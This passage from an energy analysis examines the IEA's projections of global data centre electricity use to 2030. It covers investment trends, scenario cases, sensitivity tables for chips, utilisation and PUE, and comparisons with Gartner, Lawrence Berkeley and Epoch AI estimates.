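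The largest companies' spending plans are hard to reconcile with an unchanged projection. The IEA estimates that the Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. JRJ reports that global investment was $565 billion in 2025. If it rose by 75% in 2026, in line with those plans, it would reach about $990 billion. Investment would then have to fall to an average of about $730 billion a year from 2027 to 2030 to keep the five-year total at $3.9 trillion.

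Several things could explain this. Capital spending by the large companies includes warehouses and other projects, and smaller investors may be increasing their spending more slowly. Higher prices, especially for memory, also mean the same money buys less computing. The IEA cites the 2025 report as the source of its investment chart, so the $3.9 trillion may not include these increases. Even so, the spending plans are probably the best evidence that the Base Case is too low.

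Developers increasingly depend on outside investors to carry out their plans. Normally cash-rich AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. The IEA expected capital spending to absorb almost all the cash that the largest companies generated in 2026. By October 2026 the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

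Investor sentiment can change much faster than a data centre can be built. Between March and October 2025, the stock market value of "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, rose by 110%. By February 2026 they had lost almost all of that gain. Large cloud companies can more easily keep building through such a fall because they have other profitable businesses, but smaller developers may have to cancel projects.

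The conditions in the IEA's Headwinds Case include a loss of confidence, slower adoption of AI and local limits on construction. Consumption in that case reaches only about 670 TWh in 2030, according to Cyprus Mail's report of the 2025 figures. A credit squeeze could therefore push consumption well below the Base Case, whereas physical bottlenecks such as slow turbine deliveries mainly limit how far consumption can rise above it.

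### Can money clear the bottlenecks by 2030?

Optimists argue that AI companies can afford almost any price for power. Energy, including the grid and power plants, accounts for only 20% of data centre investment in the Base Case. Companies can pay for new substations, outbid other customers for turbines, install batteries or accept an interruptible connection. High prices also encourage manufacturers to expand, and governments are under pressure to speed up permits. Construction at the 93 tracked sites is evidence that well-funded companies often overcome these limits.

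When a data centre developer outbids a utility for a turbine, the grid gets its new power plant later, and other data centres may have to wait longer for connections. The total supply of turbines grows only when manufacturers produce more, and the largest have chosen to expand slowly. Paying more also does little to resolve a planning dispute or speed up a transmission line that needs permission from hundreds of landowners.

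For 2030, the lead times make the second argument more convincing, at least for growth as fast as in the 2025 version of Lift-Off. They don't rule out consumption exceeding the Base Case by a smaller amount. Raising consumption from 945 to 1,000 TWh would take about 13 GW more capacity at 48% load, which a combination of on-site gas, interruptible connections and fuller use of existing sites could plausibly provide.

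Money should matter more after 2030, because the factories, power lines and power plants that companies are paying for now will be operating. Delayed projects would also start to open. The IEA's Base Case doesn't fully reflect this, since the yearly increase in consumption nearly halves after 2030. If the bottlenecks are mainly postponing demand, as the IEA argues, growth should slow less than that unless companies cancel many of the delayed projects.

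## How far the 2030 figure moves when the assumptions change

If manufacturers ship 10% more or fewer AI chips than expected between 2026 and 2030, the IEA's 2030 figure changes by about 47 TWh. That is nearly the difference between 950 and 1,000 TWh, and about nine times the revision from 945 to 950 TWh. A one-year delay to all construction would change the figure by about 120 TWh. The IEA's alternatives to its Base Case now cover a much narrower range than in 2025, and a serious fall in investment could take consumption below the lowest of them.

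### The four cases

In 2025 the IEA set out three alternatives to the Base Case. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster, and developers build data centres sooner because supply chains are more resilient and developers are more flexible about where to build and how to get power. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, but better software, hardware and buildings reduce the electricity needed to meet it. In the Headwinds Case, people adopt AI more slowly than expected, and local bottlenecks and tight supply chains hold back construction.

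| Case | 2030, April 2025 version (TWh) | 2030, April 2026 version (TWh) | 2035, April 2025 version (TWh) | 2035, April 2026 version (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | About 1,245 | 1,008 | Over 1,700 | 1,637 |
| Base | 945 | 945 | About 1,200 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | About 800 | 868 | About 970 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | About 670 | 833 | About 700 | 942 |

The older 2030 totals for Lift-Off and High Efficiency are calculated, the first as three times the 2024 level and the second as 15% below the Base Case. The older Headwinds figure comes from Cyprus Mail. The range projected in 2025 for 2035 was about 700 to just over 1,700 TWh, or from less than 2% to about 4.4% of world electricity demand.

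In April 2026 the IEA kept all four cases but narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest totals for 2030 from about 575 to 175 TWh. The Headwinds Case total rose by about a quarter for 2030 and a third for 2035, although the IEA described both that case and the High Efficiency Case as "largely unchanged" apart from diverging somewhat later from the Base Case. Consumption in the Headwinds Case now keeps growing by 2.5% a year after 2030, whereas in the 2025 version it levelled off at around 700 TWh.

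The Headwinds total for 2030 rose by about 160 TWh, two-thirds as much as the Lift-Off total fell. *The IEA Weighs in* lists only the Lift-Off cut as a significant revision.

The IEA had good reason to raise its lowest case. After the growth of 2025, consumption would reach 670 TWh in 2030 only if growth dropped at once to under 7% a year. The new figure of 833 TWh requires 11% a year. It is less clear that the range as a whole should be so narrow. The IEA's data tables show how little the inputs for 2030 vary:

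| Case, April 2026 version | Computing equipment | Average load | PUE | Consumption in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 185 GW | 48% | 1.29 | 1,008 TWh |
| Base | 174 GW | 48% | 1.29 | 945 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 164 GW | 48% | 1.24 | 868 TWh |
| Headwinds | 148 GW | 48% | 1.33 | 833 TWh |

For 2030, the Lift-Off Case is the Base Case with 6% more equipment. In the Headwinds Case, hyperscale sites have 21 GW less computing equipment than in the Base Case and colocation sites have 10 GW less, but enterprise sites have 6 GW more. Enterprise sites use more electricity for cooling, so total consumption is only 12% lower than in the Base Case, although there is 15% less equipment.

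The High Efficiency Case saves 77 TWh in 2030. About 45 TWh of this comes from computing equipment that uses less electricity, and the rest from a lower average PUE. The new version assumes that enterprise sites have 16 GW of computing equipment in 2030, the same as in 2025. This is less extreme than the assumption in the 2025 version, which left them with 2 GW.

Average load is 48% in every case, so none of them shows how consumption would change if AI servers ran harder than expected or were idle more often. The omission is serious because load affects consumption as directly as the number of servers does.

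### The World Energy Outlook's own scenarios

Press coverage of the November 2026 Outlook doesn't make clear whether the IEA kept the four cases, or what it projects for data centres in scenarios other than Stated Policies.

The Outlook's scenarios probably differ little on data centres before 2030, because they mainly vary government policy, while the number of AI chips depends on manufacturers and their customers. Efficiency rules for buildings would make almost no difference. If each type of site in the Base Case had the PUE of the High Efficiency Case, consumption in 2030 would be about 8 TWh lower.

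Policies on grid connections and permits could matter more, since they affect how soon sites open. But grid projects take so long that a new policy would have to work quickly to change the 2030 total. The four cases are therefore a better guide to the uncertainty about data centres than the Outlook's scenarios are.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The calculations below are independent arithmetic on the IEA's published figures, not results from its model. They start from 950 TWh in 2030, of which AI-focused data centres use 465 TWh. Each calculation changes only one assumption.

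| Change | Effect on the 2030 total | Multiple of the 5 TWh revision |
|---|---|---|
| All new sites open a year late | −120 TWh | 24 |
| AI servers last six years instead of five | +57 TWh | 11 |
| Consumption in 2025 was really 5% higher or lower | ±48 TWh | 10 |
| AI chip shipments are 10% higher or lower every year from 2026 to 2030 | ±47 TWh | 9 |
| Utilisation at AI-focused sites is 10% higher or lower | ±47 TWh | 9 |
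| PUE at AI-focused sites is 10% higher or lower | ±47 TWh | 9 |
| Total consumption grows one percentage point faster each year | +42 TWh | 8 |
| A fifth of new sites open a year late | −24 TWh | 5 |

The 5 TWh revision is tiny by comparison. It equals two weeks of growth in data centre electricity use in 2030, or the effect of changing the number of AI chips in use by about 1%.

#### Growth and delay

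Consumption in 2030, in TWh, is 485 × (1 + g)⁵, where 485 is consumption in 2025 and g is the average annual growth rate. At 14.4% a year, consumption reaches 950 TWh, and at 15.4% it reaches 992 TWh. The extra percentage point adds about 5 TWh in the first year and 42 TWh by 2030, because it applies to a larger total each year.

If annual growth is one percentage point higher in AI-focused data centres alone, the 2030 total rises by only 19 TWh, because they start from about 150 TWh. To add 50 TWh, their growth would have to average 28% a year instead of 25%.

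If everything slips by a year, data centres will use in 2030 the electricity they would otherwise have used in 2029. With steady growth of 14.4% a year, that is 950 TWh divided by 1.144, or about 830 TWh, almost exactly the total in the new Headwinds Case.

A delay to every site is unlikely. If a fifth of new capacity opened a year late, in line with the IEA's 2025 estimate of projects at risk, consumption in 2030 would be about 24 TWh lower. Delays would have to be longer or far more common to cancel the effect of a 10% rise in chip shipments.

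#### Chips, utilisation and PUE

A 10% change in the number of servers, their utilisation or PUE has the same effect, 46.5 TWh on a base of 465 TWh, because the IEA's formula multiplies the three together. However, the three assumptions aren't equally likely to be wrong by 10%.

PUE is the assumption least likely to change by 10%. If AI-focused sites average 1.2, a 10% rise would take them to 1.32, about the Base Case level for colocation sites in 2030. A 10% fall would take them to 1.08, better than the hyperscale average of 1.10. A change of 0.05 is more realistic and would move the total by about 19 TWh.

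The average power drawn by AI servers is much harder to estimate. The IEA's average load for hyperscale sites in 2030 is 51%. If the IEA also used 51% for AI equipment and the true figure were 60%, consumption would be about 80 TWh higher than projected.

A 10% rise in the share of computing capacity in use would add less to the 2030 total than a 10% rise in average power, because servers draw power even when idle. If AI servers idle at 35% of their maximum power, going from 60% to 66% of capacity raises their power only from 74% to 78% of the maximum. The 2030 total would then rise by about 25 TWh instead of 47 TWh.

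The growth rate of chip shipments is probably the most important uncertainty, because its effect accumulates over several years. The next table uses the same simple model as before, in which every server lasts five years and power per chip doesn't change. Shipments in the Base Case grow by about 17% a year.

| Annual growth in AI chip shipments, 2025 to 2030 | Shipments in 2030 (2025 = 1) | Total consumption in 2030 |
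|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | About 770 TWh |
| 10% | 1.6 | About 865 TWh |
| 17% | 2.2 | 950 TWh |
| 21% | 2.6 | About 1,005 TWh |
| 25% | 3.1 | About 1,065 TWh |
| 30% | 3.7 | About 1,150 TWh |

Four extra percentage points of growth in chip shipments would therefore be enough to produce the November figure of roughly 1,000 TWh. Even if shipments didn't grow at all, consumption would still rise by almost 60% from its 2025 level, because the installed base would keep growing.

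The effect of a chip shortfall also depends on when it happens. A 10% shortfall in 2030 alone would cut that year's consumption by at most 12 TWh, because most of the servers running in 2030 will be older and some of the missing chips would have run for only part of the year.

#### Server lifetimes

How long AI servers last could affect electricity consumption in 2030 more than a 10% change in sales. Keeping servers for six years instead of five would add about 57 TWh, because those shipped in 2025 would still be running, while retiring them after four years would cut consumption by about 66 TWh.

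Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because older chips tend to draw less power than new ones. But nobody has much experience with AI servers at this scale. The IEA's unpublished values for AI servers' lifetime and utilisation would be far more useful for checking the Base Case than the project pipeline of every country.

#### When several assumptions change together

If shipments, utilisation and PUE were all 10% higher, AI-focused sites would use a third more electricity, and the total would rise by about 155 TWh. If all three were 10% lower, the total would fall by about 125 TWh. If the three 10% errors were independent, a typical combined error would be about 80 TWh, because some would offset others.

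But the errors aren't independent, because owners have more reason to keep their chips busy when chips are scarce. A 10% shortfall in chips together with a 10% rise in utilisation would lower the total by only about 5 TWh (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99). The projection can therefore stay nearly the same even when its assumptions change a lot, and the IEA's two reports don't give enough detail to rule this out.

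### How outside projections compare

Other organisations' projections often cover different years and places, so the IEA's figures need some adjustment before the two can be usefully compared. Three outside estimates are particularly useful, one for the world, one for the United States, and one for AI alone in the United States.

| Estimate | What it covers | Outside figure | Comparable IEA figure |
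|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | World, 2025 | 448 TWh | 485 TWh |
| Gartner | World, 2030 | 980 TWh | 945 to 950 TWh |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | United States, 2023 | 176 TWh | 154 TWh |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | United States, 2028 | 325 to 580 TWh | About 330 TWh |
| Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute | AI in the United States, 2030 | Over 50 GW | About 210 TWh |

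#### The world total

The market research firm Gartner's November 2025 projection for 2030 is only about 3% or 4% above the IEA's, but it starts from a lower level and grows faster, by 17% a year instead of 14%. If Gartner has the right level for 2025 and the IEA has the right growth rate, consumption in 2030 will be about 880 TWh.

The two organisations disagree more about AI than about the total. Gartner puts AI-optimised servers at 93 TWh in 2025 and 432 TWh in 2030. The IEA's 2025 growth rate for accelerated servers gives about 80 TWh in 2025 and 300 TWh in 2030. The 2025 figures are close enough to suggest that both count roughly the same machines. For 2030, Gartner's figure is about 130 TWh higher for AI servers and about 100 TWh lower for everything else, including cooling. The totals are similar largely because these differences offset each other.

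#### The United States

The IEA's estimate of US data centre consumption in 2023 is 22 TWh lower than the one in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024), even though the IEA takes its method and many of its inputs from that laboratory.

The most likely cause of the gap is how the IEA divides the world's servers among regions. It attributes 43% of world consumption in 2023 to the United States. A share of 49% would match the laboratory's estimate without changing the world total. Differences in PUE could also explain part of the gap.

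If US data centre demand grows steadily along the IEA's path, it reaches about 330 TWh in 2028, near the bottom of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's range. That range is 255 TWh wide for the United States alone, while the IEA's four global cases for 2030 span 175 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues varied the number of AI chips shipped, how hard operators run them and the efficiency of cooling. The IEA keeps average load the same in every case, which explains part of the difference.

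The laboratory published its range before the memory shortage, so the upper end, 580 TWh in 2028, now looks hard to reach. US consumption would have to grow by 37% a year from its 2025 level to get there. But the middle of the range, about 450 TWh, is still more than the IEA projects for the United States in 2030.

The IEA's electricity forecast agrees closely with its Base Case for the United States. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that US electricity demand will grow by more than 420 TWh over five years, with data centres accounting for about half of that, or about 210 TWh. The Base Case increase is 202 TWh. Because both figures come from the IEA, their agreement mainly shows that the agency's projections are consistent with each other.

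#### AI capacity in the United States

In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that AI in the United States could need more than 50 GW of power capacity by 2030. At the IEA's average load of 48%, 50 GW would use about 210 TWh a year, compared with about 260 TWh at 60%.

The IEA doesn't publish a comparable figure for AI-focused sites in the United States. If the country has the same share of them as of all data centres in 2030, about 45%, its AI-focused sites use 210 TWh. The two projections then match at the lower load and differ by a quarter at the higher one. The United States probably has a larger share of AI-focused sites than of ordinary ones, which would make the IEA's figure higher and the estimates closer than the 60% calculation suggests.

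### Is the IEA's figure too low?

The argument that the IEA's 2030 figure is too low starts with spending. If world investment in data centres reaches about $990 billion in 2026, in line with the growth in company plans, and then stays there, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be $4.95 trillion, about $1 trillion more than the Base Case needs. At $45,000 per kilowatt, the extra money would pay for about 23 GW of capacity, which would use nearly 100 TWh a year at 48% load. Consumption in 2030 could then reach about 1,050 TWh.

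Chip production could also exceed the Base Case. If additions of accelerated servers grow at the same rate as chip shipments and reach 20 GW a year in 2030, they total about 23 GW over 2026 and 2027. That is less than half the 50 GW allowed by the memory limit the IEA cites. The other 27 GW would use about 170 TWh a year at 60% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2.

In the IEA's June slides, *Powering the Digital Economy*, Kauf (2026) links the projected consumption to rapid growth in new uses such as AI agents. If agents spread faster than the IEA expects, companies will have customers for more chips than the Base Case includes.

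Some of the regional figures look much too low. In the Base Case, capacity in the Middle East rises from 0.4 GW in 2025 to 0.7 GW in 2030, although developers there plan almost 10 GW. A single 1 GW site at 48% load would use 4.2 TWh a year, more than the 3 TWh that the IEA projects for the whole region. In the European Union, planned projects total 2.3 times the capacity already installed, but in the Base Case Europe's capacity grows by only about 60% between 2025 and 2030.

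The regional figures are weak evidence that the world total is too low, because the IEA gets them by dividing the world's servers among regions. A chip installed in Abu Dhabi can't also run in Texas, so a data centre boom in the Middle East would raise world electricity consumption only if manufacturers produced more chips or owners used them more heavily.

The main reply to the argument about spending is that the same money can buy different amounts of equipment. The extra $1 trillion is equal to 27% of the investment in the Base Case, so if costs per kilowatt rise by 27%, the extra money adds no capacity. Expensive memory has already pushed costs up. Companies may also pay for buildings and power plants years before the servers start running.

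The argument about chips has a similar weakness. The 50 GW is the most that memory supply would allow, and manufacturers need other components as well. Owners then need sites with enough power. Long waits for grid connections make it unlikely that all the extra servers could be running by 2028, though some could replace older machines at existing sites.

These replies are stronger against a figure of 1,150 TWh than against 1,050 TWh. A moderate overshoot is possible even if the grid queues aren't cleared, as long as costs stay fairly stable, spending holds at its 2026 level and developers keep finding power for a little more capacity each year than the IEA expects.

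### Is the IEA's figure too high?

Speculative projects, often cited by people who think data centre projections are inflated, are a good reason to doubt forecasts that add up connection requests but a weak reason to doubt the Base Case, which follows chip shipments. Chip buyers could also order equipment for sites that never open, but they would notice fairly soon because unused chips cost far more than a place in the connection queue.

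The IEA's own record better supports the sceptics. Its January 2024 projection for data centres and cryptocurrency in 2026 now looks about 20% too high. If its 2030 projection of 950 TWh is too high by the same proportion, consumption that year will be about 790 TWh.

The IEA has since replaced the method behind that estimate with a more detailed model, though one year of results is too little to show that the new model is better. The old error also included cryptocurrency mining, which depends on coin prices and has little to do with AI chips.

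A fall in investment is the most serious risk. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centre growth will be "sensitive to market sentiment" because companies can no longer pay for all of it themselves. Investors showed some caution in the winter of 2025–26. The largest cloud companies gained around $2 trillion in market value between March and October 2025, and the leading chip designers gained $2.5 trillion, but both groups' values then stagnated until February 2026.

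The table shows what would happen if AI chip shipments fell to half of the Base Case level and stayed there through 2030. The effect on electricity use in 2030 would depend heavily on when the fall came.

| First year of halved shipments | Total consumption in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 2027 | About 750 TWh |
| 2028 | About 790 TWh |
| 2029 | About 835 TWh |
| 2030 | About 890 TWh |

Consumption would still be far above its 2025 level in every row, because the chips companies had already bought would keep running. It might fall further if the same crisis left many of those chips idle. But bankrupt owners might sell their servers cheaply, and low prices could attract new users.

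A fall would leave 2030 consumption at or above the new Headwinds Case's 833 TWh only if it began in 2029 or later. The 2025 version, at about 670 TWh, covered an earlier crash much better. The IEA has made its lowest case less useful, by raising it, to a utility that wants to know what happens if the boom ends before its new power lines are ready.

Company plans showed little sign of such a fall in late 2026. The largest technology companies intended to spend slightly more than they had planned in the spring, though these plans can change within a quarter.

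The evidence for an overshoot is currently stronger, because spending only has to hold steady to cause one, while a large shortfall requires shipments to drop sharply by 2028. Steady spending could bring 2030 consumption to about 1,050 TWh, above the IEA's highest case, Lift-Off, and a crash in 2028 could leave it at 790 TWh, below the lowest case, Headwinds.
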